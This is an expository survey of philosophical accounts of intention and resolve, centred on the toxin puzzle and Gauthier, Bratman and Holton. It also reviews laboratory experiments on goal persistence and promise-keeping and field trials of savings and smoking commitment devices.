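On Ainslie's own explanation of willpower, Petra can take the $100 without acting against her preferences. Suppose the same choice recurs every three days, and she believes she will choose the same way the next six times as she does now. On day 10, seven payments of $50 are worth about 84 to her and seven of $100 about 86, so she waits. But she has to believe both that waiting now will lead her to wait in future and that taking the $50 now will mean never waiting. Holton doubts that a reasonable person would believe the second. Many smokers give up only after several failed attempts, so one more cigarette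 does not show that a smoker will never stop. And if Petra does believe it, she is again only acting on her strongest desire, and her earlier decision matters to her as evidence of what she will do later.

### The toxin puzzle

Petra gets the $100 for waiting, but *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes an offer in which carrying out an intention brings no benefit.

A billionaire shows Petra a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether she has that intention. If she does, she will receive the money hours before she is due to drink, and she is free to change her mind and still keep the money.

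By tomorrow afternoon, Petra will either have the million or not, and drinking the toxin will only make her ill. She can see tonight that she will have no reason to drink it, so she cannot seriously intend to. She might plan to form the intention and drop it after midnight, but someone who plans to drop an intention does not really have it.

The contract forbids Petra to arrange for a hitman to kill her, or for all her money to go to a political party she hates, if she fails to drink. She also may not pay a hypnotist to implant the intention or arrange to forget how the offer works. Kavka notes that promising herself to drink could help if she were one of those "strange people" who take pride in never releasing themselves from such promises, but he stipulates that she is not. Such a person treats her own undertakings as binding and might well win the million. *So why can't you intend to drink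 the toxin?* likewise excludes people who value steadfastness for its own sake and cites an argument by Howard Sobel that this value can make it rational to intend something that would otherwise be irrational.

Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly voluntary, and that Petra can't intend whatever she likes, just as she can't believe whatever she likes. He thinks intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting. The million dollars gives Petra a reason to *intend* to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it. If an intention were a command she gave herself, she could simply give the command at midnight.

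### Why Gauthier would drink it

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues that drinking the toxin would be rational. He begins with an example adapted from Hume. Two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart, and each would do better if they brought in both harvests together. The farmer whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida, so once his neighbour has helped him, he will gain nothing by helping in return. If he judges each act only by what will follow from it, he won't help. The neighbour knows this, so each harvests alone. The first farmer would do better if he could sincerely assure his neighbour that he will return the help, but he can do that only if he thinks he will have sufficient reason to return it when the time comes.

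Gauthier therefore assesses ways of deliberating before he assesses acts. A way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible, counting both what it makes possible and what it leads one to do. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it. So a person should keep a commitment if she expects to be better off than if she had never made it. The farmer passes this test, because exchanging help is better for him than harvesting alone. Petra passes it too, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better for her than neither. It will therefore be rational for her to drink tomorrow, and she can intend tonight to do so.

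Gauthier answers those who find this absurd by pointing out that Petra would gladly spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth set to release the toxin at eight in the morning, if the billionaire accepted that as proof of her intention. He thinks it must be better for her to make up her mind and sleep in her own bed, and he considers it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

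The test does not support every commitment. Suppose one farmer threatens to let a shared lane go to ruin if his neighbour stops helping to maintain it, and the neighbour stops anyway. Carrying out the threat would leave the farmer worse off than if he had never made it, so under the test he should not carry it out. An assurance can also fail the test through bad luck. Suppose harvesting alone is worth 5 to the farmer, while exchanging help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 and a 20% chance of being worth nothing. Assuring his neighbour that he will return help, and doing so whatever happens, is worth 6.4 on average. But if he is unlucky, keeping the assurance leaves him with 0, less than the 5 he would have had without it, so under the test he should break it. His neighbour gets 9 by working alone, 10 if the farmer returns the help, and 0 if he doesn't. If the farmer will keep his word only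 when he is lucky, the neighbour can expect only 8 on average from helping, so he refuses. Gauthier's remedy is to apply the test to general policies, so that a person can keep a disadvantageous assurance if the policy behind it has left her better off.

Derek Parfit's objection is more serious. Parfit (2001) imagines someone who would have died some time ago had he not become disposed to ignore threats. A man now threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Because the disposition has done its owner more good than harm, Gauthier's view implies that he should refuse and be blown up. But handing over the coconut wouldn't take away the years he has already had. Petra's million is likewise safe by the afternoon. A defender of Gauthier could rightly say that she would never have got it without being willing to drink. That explains why she should want to be someone who would drink,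 but not what she achieves by drinking.

### Why Bratman would not

Michael Bratman agrees with Kavka that Petra should not drink the toxin. Bratman's main opponent here is McClennen, who thinks she should drink it because she gains by being resolute. McClennen argues that Bratman's own theory supports this view. Bratman values stable intentions partly because they help people coordinate, and Petra tonight and Petra tomorrow seem to have a coordination problem. Tonight's Petra needs tomorrow's to drink, and both will be richer if they coordinate.

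Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, replies with J. J. C. Smart's objection to rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow whichever rules have the best consequences. Suppose that a rule of keeping promises generally has the best consequences, but someone can see that breaking one promise, made to a dying person on a desert island, would do more good. If she accepted the rule only because of its consequences, it is hard to see why she should follow it here. Smart called this "superstitious rule-worship". Petra would be making the same mistake if she adopted a policy of resoluteness for its benefits and then drank the toxin when she could see that drinking it had no benefit. Bratman allows that a designer might build such a policy into a machine, since the designer would not have to justify each act to herself.

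Other philosophers reject Gauthier's argument without accepting all of Kavka's. In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy denies that a rational intention makes the intended act rational, rejecting both Gauthier's argument for this claim and the argument that intending is promising oneself. In *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, Mele (1996) criticises both Gauthier and McClennen, and examines whether the puzzle supports Kavka's two conclusions. Bratman's answer has the drawback that Petra doesn't get the million. But rational people will naturally end up poorer when someone rewards irrational intentions, and that doesn't show that they reason badly.

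### Making a foolish act reasonable

Petra could intend to drink the toxin if a decision always gave her a sufficient reason to carry it out. The standard objection to this idea is that it permits bootstrapping, which means making an act reasonable merely by deciding on it. Suppose Petra decides on a whim to walk ten miles home through a thunderstorm when she could take a free bus. Walking is still foolish after she decides to do it.

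The objection is strongest against the claim that a decision always gives *sufficient* reason to act. A weaker claim is that it gives some reason. Petra would then have a little more reason to walk than before, but she should still take the bus. Even this seems odd, because her whim would count in favour of getting soaked, and it could determine what she should do if the alternatives were closer. Bratman sees a kind of double counting here. Petra normally forms an intention because of how she evaluates her options, so if the intention were a separate reason, the same evaluation would count twice.

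People nevertheless feel that something is wrong when a person decides to do a thing, never reverses the decision, and doesn't do it. One can explain this without counting the decision as a reason. Petra's mistake is getting on the bus while still intending to walk, and she can correct it by dropping the intention.

*The Bootstrapping Objection* (Piller 2013) argues that the objection fails in every version, concentrating on John Broome's. Bales and Handfield (2021) defend the idea that resolutions in particular are reasons. Temptation often changes what a person wants and what she thinks best, so giving in can seem rational given her present beliefs and desires but irrational given her resolution. If the resolution is itself a reason, this apparent conflict between two standards becomes an ordinary weighing of that reason against the tempting desire.

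One could also restrict the kinds of decision that create reasons. On Ruth Chang's view, a person can create will-based reasons only when her other reasons leave her options on a par, so such reasons could never make it reasonable to walk home in the storm. Nor could they help Petra win the million, because her other reasons clearly count against drinking. Gauthier's test also excludes the walk, because it leaves Petra worse off than if she had decided nothing. Both restrictions avoid the worst cases of bootstrapping, but a defender of either still has to explain how a decision adds a reason in the remaining cases.

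### Leaving the question closed

Bratman and Holton try to show that people can rationally keep to their decisions even if decisions are not reasons. Both focus on what happens *before* a person reopens the question.

Suppose Petra has decided to go to the theatre, and finds on arriving that tickets cost more than she expected. If she thought it over, she would go to a concert instead. But thinking takes time, and she has already booked a table near the theatre and arranged to meet a friend there. Bratman points out that the concert may not be enough of an improvement to justify reconsidering. She cannot calculate every time whether reconsidering is worthwhile, since that would take more deliberation. Instead, she relies on habits that lead her to reconsider some decisions and not others.

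On Bratman's view, these habits are reasonable if they serve her well enough in the long run, partly by making it possible for other people to plan with her. When a reasonable habit stops her from reconsidering, it is reasonable for her to go to the theatre, even if she would have chosen the concert when deciding from scratch. But if it is obvious to her that reconsidering would be worth it, she must reconsider, unless she has a special reason to distrust her own judgement. The account therefore does not require her to drink the toxin, because the advantage of changing her mind is so obvious in that case.

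In *Rational Resolve* (2004), Holton applies a similar idea to temptation. He starts from evidence that temptation changes people's beliefs as well as their desires, and not always irrationally. A smoker who has resolved to stop may come to believe at a party that one more cigarette would be best. If she keeps her resolution while believing this, she seems to be acting against her own judgement. Holton replies that she need not form that belief. It can be rational for her not to reconsider either what she will do or what it would be best to do. She would conclude that she should smoke if she thought about it, but she doesn't think about it, so the change of belief remains merely potential.

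This helps only if she can keep from thinking about it. Bruxvoort raises a difficulty for theories on which a resolution consists of an intention and a second attitude that protects it, such as an intention not to be swayed. Temptation makes the reasons for smoking very vivid, and a smoker who finds them convincing may give up both attitudes.

It also leaves out the smoker who has already reopened the question and sincerely concluded that she should smoke one last time. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) proposes that she treat this as a disagreement with her own past judgement. If a sensible friend disagreed with her, she would have some reason to doubt her conclusion, and her earlier judgement gives her the same reason if she was sensible when she made it. This seems right for many temptations, especially when she made the earlier judgement calmly and is making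 the present one with a cigarette in front of her. But the proposal treats her past judgement as evidence about what is best, and that evidence would be just as strong if she had judged that she should stop but never resolved to do so.

### Future regret

Bratman agrees that more is needed when someone has reconsidered. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), he discusses a person who enjoys wine at dinner but can't work afterwards if she has a second glass, so she has a policy of drinking only one. During dinner, she regularly comes to value a second glass that night more than stopping at one, though she still thinks one glass a night is the better pattern.

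Bratman thinks that because stable policies are useful, there is a presumption in favour of keeping this one even after she has reconsidered it. She needs a justification for departing from the policy, but the presumption is not a further reason to refuse the wine, since treating it as one would risk bootstrapping. Normally a clear present preference for something else is justification enough, and a person who ignored such a preference would be guilty of "policy worship". The second glass is different because she knows that she would regret drinking it and would be glad to have refused. A planner normally identifies with how she will see things later, so the expected regret undermines the authority of her preference at dinner, and the presumption stands.

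This distinguishes Petra's two problems, which McClennen treats alike. If she takes the $50 on day 10, she will probably regret it on day 12, and if she waits, she will be glad she did. If she does not drink the toxin, she will be rich and healthy and have nothing to regret.

However, what people later regret can depend on whether they gave in. Suppose Petra resolves to leave a well-paid job and become a teacher, then accepts a raise and stays. After a few comfortable years, she may be pleased that she stayed, though she might have been equally pleased with teaching. She would not regret abandoning her resolution, but she may still have been weak to do so.

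Bratman's second argument does not depend on regret. The diner's one-glass policy organises her thinking and conduct over months, whereas her preference for the second glass governs only this evening. He thinks attitudes that organise a person's life over time have a stronger claim to count as her own point of view, so it can be rational for the diner to follow her policy. This seems plausible for the wine, but less so for someone whose long-standing policy of saving every penny has organised her whole life and made it miserable, and who for one evening sees the point of going out to dinner.

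### Deciding again

On all of these accounts, an earlier decision can influence what is rational later. Ferrero denies that it does so by itself. In *Making Up One's Self*, he argues that a decision about the future does not cause the later act, change the later situation, or give the agent a reason to do what she decided. It guides action only if she makes the decision again when the time comes, as if from scratch.

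Ferrero argues that such an agent can still plan if she can count on staying rational, because she can then predict what she will decide and plan around the prediction, much as she might plan around a reliable colleague. She can also renew a decision without going through all the arguments again. People with limited time can leave the assessment to their earlier selves and endorse it when they act.

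Petra's money is a hard test for this account. On day 0 she can predict that on day 10 she will decide to take the $50. Ferrero allows her to make preparatory arrangements, but then she waits for the $100 largely because of the arrangements. If she instead endorses her earlier assessment on day 10, she may wait without them. But then her present endorsement moves her, and she could have withheld it without failing to honour anything. Her decisions may persist very well, but on this account the earlier decision does not bind her.

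Hinchman (2017) asks how forming an intention can make it rational to follow through even when the person would abandon the intention if she deliberated again, and he finds Holton's and Bratman's answers unsatisfactory. He thinks that when people commit themselves, they expect their later selves to be "swept along" by a story about themselves in which they are already taking part. Someone halfway through marathon training may get up at six because that comes next in her story. This describes familiar experiences well, but people can also be swept along in bad marriages and failing businesses, so being swept along does not by itself show that they should go on.

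### Persistence and binding

The arguments about the drawbacks of reconsidering, about Holton's smoker and about future regret justify habits of persistence. Petra would gain a great deal by not reopening every question, by trusting what she thought in calmer moments and by taking account of what she will regret. She could do all of this without thinking that she owes anything to her earlier decisions. Bratman's presumption comes closest to binding her, because the policy itself shifts the burden of proof. But the policy does this only because stable policies are useful, and the presumption gives way when she has a clear present preference that she will not regret acting on.

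Gauthier's argument goes further, because the farmer gets help, and Petra gets the million, only by being prepared to treat a past decision as settling what to do after its benefits have arrived. This is a good reason to want to be someone who treats herself as bound. But Parfit's objection shows that it is not a reason to keep each commitment when the time comes, and neither Gauthier nor McClennen has a convincing answer to it. The view that resolutions are themselves reasons would directly justify treating them as binding, but its defenders need to explain why some decisions create reasons and whims do not.

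The farmer also has a moral reason to keep his assurance. His neighbour spent a week bringing in the farmer's crops because he trusted it, so breaking it would wrong him. Gauthier deliberately leaves morality out of his argument, but this may be the best reason for the farmer to think himself bound. Petra has no such reason to drink the toxin, since the billionaire has told her that she need not.

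## Laboratory experiments on keeping to intentions and promises

A philosopher can stipulate what Petra wants and believes when she keeps to a plan, but an experimenter has to infer people's desires and beliefs from what they do. Someone who sticks to a goal in a laboratory may be committed to it, but she may also be continuing out of inertia, avoiding the effort of making a new plan, or trying to look consistent to others.

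### Two restaurants on a grid

In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had 50 students at Zhejiang University play a computer game. Each student used the arrow keys to steer a hungry figure across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two restaurants, which were the same number of steps away. The experimenters asked students to take as few steps as possible and offered a bonus for efficiency, but never mentioned intentions or commitment. They warned that the figure had a 10% chance of drifting into a neighbouring cell at each step.

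Each student played ten rounds. The drifts were random in the first nine, but the experimenters engineered one in the tenth. They waited until the figure first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, then pushed it one cell in the opposite direction, which made the other restaurant nearer. None of the students noticed anything unusual.

Suppose a student called Lin starts in column 8, row 3, with restaurants at column 4, row 9 and column 12, row 9. Each is 4 + 6 = 10 steps away. She goes up three cells, which leaves her 7 steps from both, and then presses the right arrow. The figure lands in column 7 instead of column 9. The left restaurant is now 3 + 3 = 6 steps away and the right one 5 + 3 = 8, so carrying on to the right one takes two more steps than switching to the left. In the 2023 experiment, 35 of the 50 students (70%) carried on.

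The experimenters compared them with a program that acts purely on desires, which they built as a Markov decision process. This is a mathematical model of a series of choices in which what happens next depends only on the present state and the action chosen, and not on how the agent got there. An earlier workshop paper by Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, *Intentional Commitment as Goal Perseverance in Human Planning*, gives the details. The states are the 225 cells, and the actions are the four moves. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in one of the other neighbouring cells. The program gains 30 points for reaching either restaurant and loses 1/30 of a point for every move. It values each cell by this equation:

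V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here s is the present cell, a is a move, R is the immediate reward, and p is the probability of landing in cell s′. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so a reward loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay. A cell's value is the immediate reward of the best move plus the discounted value expected from the next cell. The program starts with rough values and recalculates them until they stop changing. It then chooses moves at random, with probabilities that heavily favour the better ones.

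If we ignore further drifts, the restaurant six steps from Lin is worth about 17.6 points to the program and the one eight steps away about 14.2. Nearly all of this difference comes from discounting, since two extra moves subtract only 1/15 of a point. With the settings in the workshop paper, the program is almost 5,000 times as likely to step left as to step back to the right. In 50 simulated runs of the tenth round, it never went to the original restaurant.

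Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, repeated the experiment with 50 new people playing alone and added three other groups of 50. In one, an assistant sat diagonally behind the player, reading a book. In another, two people played on the same map at once. In the third, players thought they were sharing the map with a person, but the program moved the second figure. The workshop paper also reported on people who played alone with a pause after every drift.

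| Condition | Number tested | Kept the original goal |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, 2023 | 50 | 70% |
| Alone, 2025 | 50 | 56% |
| Alone, 2-second pause | 20 | 30% |
| Alone, 5-second pause | 20 | 30% |
| Another person in the room | 50 | 86% |
| Beside the program, taken for a person | 50 | 88% |
| Beside another person | 50 | 92% |
| The program itself | 50 runs | 0% |

The workshop paper had already reported that 86% of people persisted with an assistant in the room, compared with 70% of those alone, a borderline difference (p = .054). The difference from the newer figure of 56% for people alone is clear (p < .001). The choice of comparison group matters less than these p-values suggest, because 86% is also well above the combined rate for the two solo groups, in which 63 of 100 people persisted.

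### Why people carried on

The program's figure is 0% because its state is only its location, so after the drift it has no record of having been heading right. Cheng and colleagues use it mainly to check that nothing else about the maps favoured the original restaurant, and it does that well. But it does not represent every agent that a Humean would call desire-driven. If Lin's dislike of changing her mind outweighs 3.4 points, a program with the same dislike and a memory of its current target would also carry on.

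The pauses give the best evidence about the effort of replanning. When people had two seconds to think after each drift, the share who persisted fell from 70% to 30%, and five seconds made no further difference. Perhaps the pause gave Lin time to work out a new route, or perhaps it only broke the rhythm of her key presses. Either way, much of the persistence in the original game seems to have come from haste. The 30% who still persisted are harder to explain, but they were only 12 of 40 people, the experimenters were still collecting data, and neither journal paper includes a pause. Bratman's planner would also reconsider more readily when there is time to think, so the drop is consistent with the planning theory, but it makes the original 70% weak evidence that people felt bound.

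A second experiment in the 2023 paper avoids some of these problems because players lose nothing by keeping a goal. Barriers on the map formed a crossroads with two equally short ways forward. One path led to a single restaurant, while the other kept both within easy reach. The program was equally likely to take either path. When the crossroads came four steps into the round, 20 students took the path to a single restaurant an estimated 86% of the time. In an online repetition with 31 people, the figure was 64%, and it fell to 34% when the round began at the crossroads. People who hadn't had time to choose a restaurant apparently preferred to keep both options open. Another 30 people played on maps where both paths kept both restaurants within reach, and they showed no preference.

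Cheng and colleagues call this "self-binding". In this report's terms it is a small precommitment, since taking the first path makes the other restaurant a worse option later. Inertia does not explain it, because someone who had merely picked a restaurant could have reached it just as quickly by the open path. Saving effort is a better explanation, since keeping track of one destination is easier than keeping track of two. But the researchers point out that comparing the paths also takes effort, and that people did the opposite at the start of a round, when saving effort would have been just as useful. Still, a person can prefer a simpler future without thinking that she owes anything to her earlier choice.

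In a third experiment, 20 students collected dots on a screen that always showed two. Whenever a student reached one, a new one appeared. If the old dot and the new one were equally far away, the students chose the old one somewhat more often and set off towards it about 50 milliseconds sooner. When one dot was five steps farther away than the other, they chose the farther dot 17% of the time if it was old, but only 4% if it was new. Cheng and colleagues infer that people had committed to their next goal before reaching the current one. However, the students had more time to look at the old dot and plan a route to it, so the results could reflect either commitment or the effort of planning a new route.

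Concern for reputation could explain why company made people more persistent. *People Expect Others to Plan with Consistency to Intention* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found that people expect others to act consistently with their intentions, so Lin might think she would look foolish if she turned round. The assistant was reading, but Lin could not be sure that he or she wasn't watching. The assistant's presence did not make people play worse in general, as they took more unnecessary steps only in the tenth round. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether players were managing their reputations or applying a standard they had internalised, a question that also bears on where commitment comes from. Reputation is less likely to explain why some people persisted alone in a private room.

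On the shared maps, people gave up a goal for somebody else. Although the experimenters had told players that it did not matter if both went to the same restaurant, people ended up at a different restaurant from the second figure in 70% of rounds when that figure was the program. They kept their first choice 97% of the time if one figure had shown its destination before the other, compared with 77% if both headed for the same restaurant at the same moment. Players seem to have treated the first figure to set off as having a claim to the restaurant. They may therefore have treated an intention as carrying some authority, but mostly when it was someone else's. Cheng, Main and colleagues (2025), in the poster *Spontaneous social coordination*, ask what would happen if people knew that the other player was an AI.

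### Progress already made

People also persist because they have already made progress. In *Building momentum* (Aenugu and O'Doherty, 2025), people chose repeatedly between goals that gave a reward only after being selected enough times. They gave too much weight to their progress and too little to each goal's chance of success. A model in which progress builds "momentum" explained their choices better than competing models did. The grid experiment largely excludes this explanation. Until the drift, every step Lin took had brought her equally close to both restaurants, so she had made no more progress toward one than the other.

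Progress does matter in a fishing game that psychologists use to study persistence. The player fills a net with crab, octopus or fish, and loses everything in it by switching to another animal. The quantities on offer keep changing, so switching is sometimes best, but people tend to persist too long. The neuroscientist Eleanor Holton (2024) argues that commitment to a goal works by directing attention towards it and away from better alternatives. She found that damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, makes people less committed, so they do better than healthy people in settings where most people persist too long.

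This resembles Richard Holton's advice to the smoker to keep her resolution by not thinking about whether to smoke. But the smoker leaves the question closed because she has resolved to, whereas the player may have just stopped noticing the octopus. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly suggest in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that such persistence can be useful anyway, because it saves mental effort, protects decisions from interference and keeps people motivated when rewards are far off.

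Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, had five language models play the fishing game 40 times each. They measured how much better switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. A perfect player would score 0, and people averaged 3.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.5) and Qwen3 32B (2.7) were close to people, while GPT-5 was more persistent (4.6). Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, switched too readily (−1.7). Claude Sonnet 4.5 never abandoned its first choice in 30 of its 40 runs and did so only once in each of the others, so it had no finite score. It was by far the most persistent player, but this is not evidence that it treated its first choice as a commitment. It had been told to score as many points as possible, and by sticking to one animal it scored fewer than people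 did.

### If-then plans

Someone can also fail to carry out an intention because she never gets round to it. An if-then plan specifies when and where she will act, for example "after breakfast on Boxing Day, I will sit down at my desk and write". Gollwitzer and Brandstätter (1997), in *Implementation Intentions and Effective Goal Pursuit*, asked students to write a report within 48 hours on how they had spent Christmas Eve, and had half of them choose a time and place to write it. More than two thirds of this half finished on time, compared with about a third of the rest. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests of such plans and found an average benefit of about 0.65 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology.

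Gollwitzer's explanation is that the plan links a situation, such as breakfast, to an act, so that a person who meets the situation acts without having to decide again. The experimenters assigned the plans at random, so the planners were not simply the keener students. Both groups had also taken on the same task for the same experimenters, so a wish to look reliable would not easily explain the difference. But the experiment does not show whether the planners did better because they remembered the report, because they did not have to work out on the day when to write it, or because they regarded the time as settled.

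Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer (2005) found that if-then plans help more when people strongly intend the goal the plans serve. The plans are therefore not mere reflexes. However, a Humean would expect the same result if the plans' effect depended on how strongly people *wanted* the goal.

### Resolve and willpower

People who resolve to resist a temptation rarely fail because they forget. In *Restricting Temptations*, Crockett and colleagues (2013) studied men who could see a mildly enjoyable erotic picture at once or wait for a more enjoyable one. In some trials the first picture remained available while they waited, and in others they could remove that option beforehand. The men waited more often when they could remove the first picture, and the more impulsive men benefited most. Those who gave in may have reversed their preference, as Petra did. But holding out doesn't show that a man kept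 a resolution, since he may have preferred the better picture throughout.

For years, the main experimental evidence that resisting temptation takes more than a strong desire came from work on "ego depletion", the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply of willpower. Baumeister and colleagues (1998) put fresh chocolate biscuits and radishes in front of hungry students and told some of them to eat only the radishes. They then gave everyone unsolvable puzzles. The radish eaters gave up after about eight minutes, while those allowed the biscuits lasted about nineteen. Richard Holton drew on such findings to argue that willpower is a distinct capacity that can tire like a muscle, even when a person's desires and resolutions stay the same.

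Large replications have since found almost no effect. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) tested it in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 people and found an average difference of 0.04 standard deviations. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) used different tasks in 36 laboratories with about 3,500 people and found a difference of 0.06. Neither figure was reliably different from zero. Holton's argument can therefore no longer rest on the claim that a few minutes of self-control noticeably weaken people's capacity for resolve. People may still have such a capacity, and it may weaken after longer or harder efforts than these experiments required.

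The depletion experiments would have been poor evidence of commitment even if they had replicated. The radish eaters were following an experimenter's instruction to avoid the biscuits, possibly out of politeness, rather than keeping a resolution of their own. How long they persisted with the puzzles might also have depended on how bored they were or what they thought the experimenter wanted.

### Promises between strangers

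In an economics experiment reported in *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) found that people who could send messages to a partner often promised to cooperate, and that those who promised usually kept their promise. They may have wanted to keep their word. Or they may have felt guilty about disappointing the partner, in which case the promise mattered only because it raised the partner's expectations.

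Christoph Vanberg (*Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, 2008) found a way to separate the two. Pairs of strangers first exchanged messages by computer, and many promised to be generous. The computer then made one person in each pair the decision-maker. She could keep €14 and leave the other person with nothing, or take €10 and have a die rolled that gave the other person a 5/6 chance of €12. Being generous therefore cost her €4 and gave the other person €10 on average.

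Before the decision-makers chose, the computer switched half of them to new recipients. Only the decision-makers learned of the switch, and those who were switched could read the messages their new recipients had exchanged with earlier partners. A switched decision-maker might thus face a recipient who had received a promise from someone else and expected just as much as her original partner did.

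If people keep promises only to avoid disappointing others, they should be just as generous to a stranger who has received a similar promise from someone else. Among those who had made a promise, nearly three quarters were generous when they stayed with the same partner, but only a little over half were when they were switched to such a stranger. Vanberg also asked decision-makers what they thought the recipients expected, and their answers did not explain the gap, so it seems to have mattered that the promise was their own.

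This design deals with the rival explanations better than the grid does. The decision-maker had not yet started doing anything when she chose, so inertia could have had little effect. She also had no complicated plan to revise. The players were anonymous, and a recipient who got nothing could not tell a broken promise from an unlucky roll, so decision-makers had little reason to worry about their reputation. The computer chose at random whom to switch, so the people who stayed with their partners were not more honest to begin with. But they had exchanged messages with their partners, whereas a switched decision-maker had only read a stranger's, so some of the difference might come from fellow feeling.

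*Promises and Expectations* (Ederer and Stremitzer, 2017) varied how much the recipient of a promise could reasonably expect by changing the reliability of a random device that affected whether the promise could be kept. People were more likely to keep their promises when the recipient expected more. Both the act of promising and the expectations it raises therefore seem to matter.

Vanberg describes his result as evidence of a preference for keeping promises, and a Humean could accept that description. But unlike Lin's possible dislike of changing direction, this preference concerns the person's own past promise and the particular person she made it to. Someone who gives up €4 because of it treats her promise as a consideration in its own right, which is close to what binding requires. However, she is bound to another person, who could complain if she broke her word. None of these experiments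 shows as clearly that people treat a private decision the same way.

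## Field trials of commitment devices

In the laboratory, people keep or drop a goal within minutes. Economists have also offered people ways to restrict their own choices for months, often with their own money at stake. These commitment devices, as economists call them, are forms of precommitment, like giving one's car keys to a neighbour.

### How a device works

Suppose Rosa wants to pay for her daughter's schooling. On her next payday she can either spend 1,500 pesos or save them for schooling that is worth 2,000 pesos to her. Today she would rather save. But when payday comes, she will count anything in the future at half its value, so the schooling will seem worth only 1,000 pesos and she will spend the money. If a bank would fine her 600 pesos for not saving, spending would gain her only 900 pesos, so she would save.

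Rosa then has no commitment to keep, just as Petra has none with her bank, so a purely inclinational agent could use the same device if it could predict its own desires.

Underestimating future temptations can cost people money. Suppose Rosa expects to count the future at 70% of its value. She then thinks the schooling will seem worth 1,400 pesos and that a fine of 150 will be enough to stop her from spending the money, since spending it would gain her only 1,350 after the fine. On payday the schooling seems worth 1,000, so she spends the money and pays the fine. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, uses a model of this kind to argue that commitment devices can harm people who only partly foresee their temptations.

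### A locked savings account

The best-known trial took place on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a small bank. The bank then offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that barred withdrawals until they reached a date or balance they had chosen. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so the restriction was its only attraction. Of the 710, 202 (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group selected for the offer than in the control group, a difference equal to about four fifths of the average client's initial savings.

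However, half of those who opened an account never added to the opening deposit of 100 pesos. The account stopped people from taking money out but left deposits up to them. Of the 62 people who chose a target balance, only six had reached it after a year.

By then 110 of the accounts with a chosen date had matured, and the owners of 109 renewed them instead of withdrawing the money. They might have been reaffirming a decision they were now free to drop. But since half of all the accounts held only 100 pesos, many may not have thought the money worth collecting.

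Survey respondents also chose between a smaller sum now and a larger one in a month, and then made the same choice with both dates six months later. Women who were impatient about the present but patient about the future were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open an account, which suggests that some of them foresaw that their preferences would reverse. Among men the difference was small and could have been due to chance.

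Some people may have wanted to protect their money from relatives rather than from themselves. A follow-up paper, *Female Empowerment* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2010), found that married women assigned to be offered the account gained more say in household decisions. Single women were, if anything, keener on the account than married women, which is evidence against husbands being the main reason for wanting it. But most single women in the area lived with their extended families, so they may have wanted to protect their money from other relatives.

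In the follow-up, people in this group were also more likely to agree that they often regretted spending money and wished they were more disciplined. Regret over spending differs from guilt over abandoning a resolution, so their answers do not show whether they felt they had abandoned one.

### A deposit against smoking

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports a trial of a harsher device, run with the same bank on 2,000 smokers. The bank offered 781 of them an account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. Smokers who then passed a urine test for nicotine got their money back. The bank gave the deposits of those who failed or didn't take the test to charity. Only 83 people (11%) signed up. On average they deposited about 550 pesos, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in that time. Twenty-nine passed the test and 54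 lost their money.

The researchers tested people again at twelve months, with little warning and no deposits at stake. Between 9% and 15% of the control group passed, depending on what one assumes about those who were not tested. The offer raised the pass rate by 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points, a large effect given how few people signed up. Another group received pocket cards with pictures of diseased lungs and rotten teeth, but the cards had no clear effect.

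Of the 29 people who had passed at six months, 14 passed again at twelve. The deposit could no longer explain why these 14 did not smoke. They may have lost the craving or regarded the question of whether to smoke as settled, and nicotine tests cannot distinguish between the two.

Three former clients gave interviews three years later. One woman, who worked in a bar where customers kept offering her cigarettes, said she had refused them for fear of losing her savings, and that this incentive disappeared when the programme ended. The device had sustained her goal, as one would expect of an inclinational agent. But she apparently stayed off cigarettes for about six months after getting her money back, which her explanation does not cover. A man who had also quit said "You must do it for yourself" and thought he would have stopped eventually without the account. This sounds more like a commitment,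 though people may misremember why they stopped smoking.

A bank employee visited most of these smokers every week to collect their deposits. About 12% signed up when the offer included these visits, compared with 4% when it did not. The visits were convenient, but they may also have put pressure on smokers by making them feel answerable to the collector. The trial does not separate any such effect from that of the money.

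### Contracts that people break

John's own trial tested whether people choose devices that are strong enough for them. It involved 913 low-income people, also on Mindanao. Most of them drew up a savings plan with a goal, a date and regular instalments. A bank offered half the sample an account that made the instalments binding. Clients who fell three instalments behind had to pay charity a fine they had chosen when signing up. The bank offered another quarter a locked account like the one in the earlier trial.

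About 27% of people offered the instalment account opened one. By their goal dates, people offered this account had saved an average of 429 pesos more than the control group, and those offered the locked account had saved 148 pesos more. But 55% of those who opened an instalment account defaulted and paid a fine of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. Four in five clients had chosen the smallest fine the bank allowed.

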